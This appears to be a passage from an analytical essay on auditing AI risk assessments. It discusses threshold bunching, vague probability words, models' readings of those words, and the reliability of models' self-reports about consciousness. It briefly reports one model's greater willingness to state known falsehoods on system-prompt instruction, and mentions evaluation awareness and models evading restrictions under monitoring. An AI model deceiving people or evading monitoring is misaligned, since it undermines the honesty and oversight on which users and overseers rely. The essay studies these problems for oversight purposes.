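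A caliper test cannot show bunching from a single estimate below a threshold. It needs at least six estimates close to the threshold for a two-sided p-value under 5 percent, even if all of them fall below it (2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 percent). The estimates must also be independent judgments, so repeated estimates of one company's research speed would not count separately.

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A company that always lowered its estimates to stay under the threshold would not have announced this.

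Even a clear cluster just below a limit could have an innocent explanation. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 percent risk, and a new model initially poses a 4 percent risk. The company adds filters, monitoring and access controls until the risk is 0.9 percent, then stops because further safeguards are expensive. If it does this for every model, its final estimates will bunch just below 1 percent, and all of them may be accurate. This explanation can't apply to estimates of the speed of research, because a filter on the finished model doesn't reduce that speed.

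Honest companies can still get estimates that are too low. Suppose the true risk is slightly above the limit, and random error gives each new assessment a 35 percent chance of falling below it. A company that reassesses up to three times and stops at the first acceptable result will pass 73 percent of the time.

To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs a dated list of safeguards with an estimate before and after each one. If the estimate falls only when the company adds a safeguard, the innocent explanation is stronger. If it falls after a change of method or definition, the analyst should recalculate the earlier estimates with the new method or definition. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) revised the thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons, so the analyst should check older results against both versions.

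Some assessments don't state a numerical threshold, so we can't test whether estimates bunch below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a biology exercise in which graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce teams' work without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, since no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but asks how much higher the estimate would have had to be to reach the threshold.

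### Probability words

Most of these tests cannot be applied to assessments that state risk in words, because a cluster of "low" ratings could represent one probability or a hundred different ones. Rounding forecasts to the intelligence agencies' official phrases made them only slightly less accurate on ordinary political questions. The loss may be much greater for catastrophic risks, where the same phrase can cover both 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

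The August report also combines several verbal judgments. Anthropic considers whether its models have serious, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in many situations. It judges this "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "unlikely" based on its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two arguments about training. Its overall verdict is "very unlikely".

Whether that follows depends on numbers that the words leave out. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and that each argument starts from even odds. If the four arguments are independent, multiplying their odds gives

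$$0.25 \times 0.54 \times 0.54 \times 0.25 \approx 0.018$$

or a probability of about 2 percent. If all four rest on the same underlying evidence, the answer stays near 20 percent.

AI models now write and read such phrases too, and the August report includes a review by Claude. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to convert eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. A human reader may therefore take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model would give it.

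The average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85 among people and about 96 among the models, rather than 100. To an average person, "the harm is likely to be prevented" therefore implies a chance of failure 15 points higher than "the harm is unlikely to get through". Anthropic uses both kinds of phrase, so a change of wording between reports could look like a change in risk.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models used words consistently. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and in a separate query asked what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average. If a model's answers take only $k$ different values, its average error is at least $25/k$, and evenly spaced values achieve this minimum.

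| Model | Different values | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Petridis and colleagues treat any error above the minimum as inconsistency, but some of that error may come from heaping. A perfectly consistent model that used only 5, 10, 50, 90 and 95 would have an average error of at least 8.4 points, compared with 5 for five evenly spaced values. Mistral-7B's error is too large for heaping to explain, and its answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

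### Models' statements about themselves

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model gave itself a 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious under a variety of prompts. This consistency shows that the answer does not depend heavily on wording. It does not show that the model weighed any evidence, because a model that had learned one suitable reply in training would be just as consistent.

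The system card for Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that the model's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across repeated interviews. But the model's most frequent concern was whether its self-reports were valid, and it often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. Training may also have produced that remark, so neither the remark nor the consistency of the ratings can establish whether the self-reports are valid.

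Researchers can distinguish a settled belief from a habit only by changing the evidence. Suppose a researcher gives the model a finding about its internal workings that the model rates as three times as likely if it is conscious as if it isn't. A belief of 15 to 20 percent should then rise to between 35 and 43 percent. An equally strong finding against consciousness should instead lower it to between 6 and 8 percent. If the model's stated probability stays at 15 to 20 percent after either finding, the model is not using the number as a belief.

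Movement in the right direction would be harder to interpret, because models often go along with what the user seems to want. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to in a system prompt and the harm seemed small. The researcher should therefore also test an equally emphatic finding that has no bearing on consciousness and so should not change the answer. Asking about other things, such as an octopus and a pocket calculator, would also help. If the model gives both 15 to 20 percent as well, the number is probably a stock answer to questions about consciousness.

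None of this would show whether the model is conscious. A model could update perfectly from a badly mistaken starting point.

### What assessors could publish

The most useful addition would be a numerical range beside each word. An assessor could write "low (0.1 to 1 percent over the next year)" and keep the same boundaries in later reports. For catastrophic risks, the boundaries should be powers of ten or similar steps. If several people contributed to the rating, the estimates they made before discussing it would show whether they agreed on "low" or compromised between very different judgments.

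Assessors could also commit in advance to what would change their minds. The Mythos Preview report has a section on observations that could alter its risk assessment. A stricter version would name the measurement, the threshold and the direction in which the rating would change. For example, assessors could commit to raising the rating if a model evades its restrictions in more than a stated share of monitored tasks. Outsiders could then check whether they followed the rule.

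Assessors could get the missing outcomes by also forecasting short-term events. Each report could include probabilities for 25 of these, such as evaluation awareness exceeding 50 percent in the next model. Four reports a year would produce 100 scored forecasts. That is far too few to study rounding to multiples of five, but it could show whether an assessor strongly favors one number or never goes above 80 percent. Good forecasts of these events would not prove that the assessors can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

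Confidentiality limits how much outsiders can check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

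An experiment on the assessors would avoid part of this problem. The company could prepare two versions of a confidential file that differ in one result, such as an incident rate of 0.3 or 3 percent, and tell everyone that some files contain altered figures. Each assessor would read one version and state a probability of serious harm. Suppose the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about three. If the altered result should change the risk tenfold, a difference of that size between the groups would be about three standard errors with five assessors in each. The company could publish the probabilities and the size of the alteration without releasing the file.
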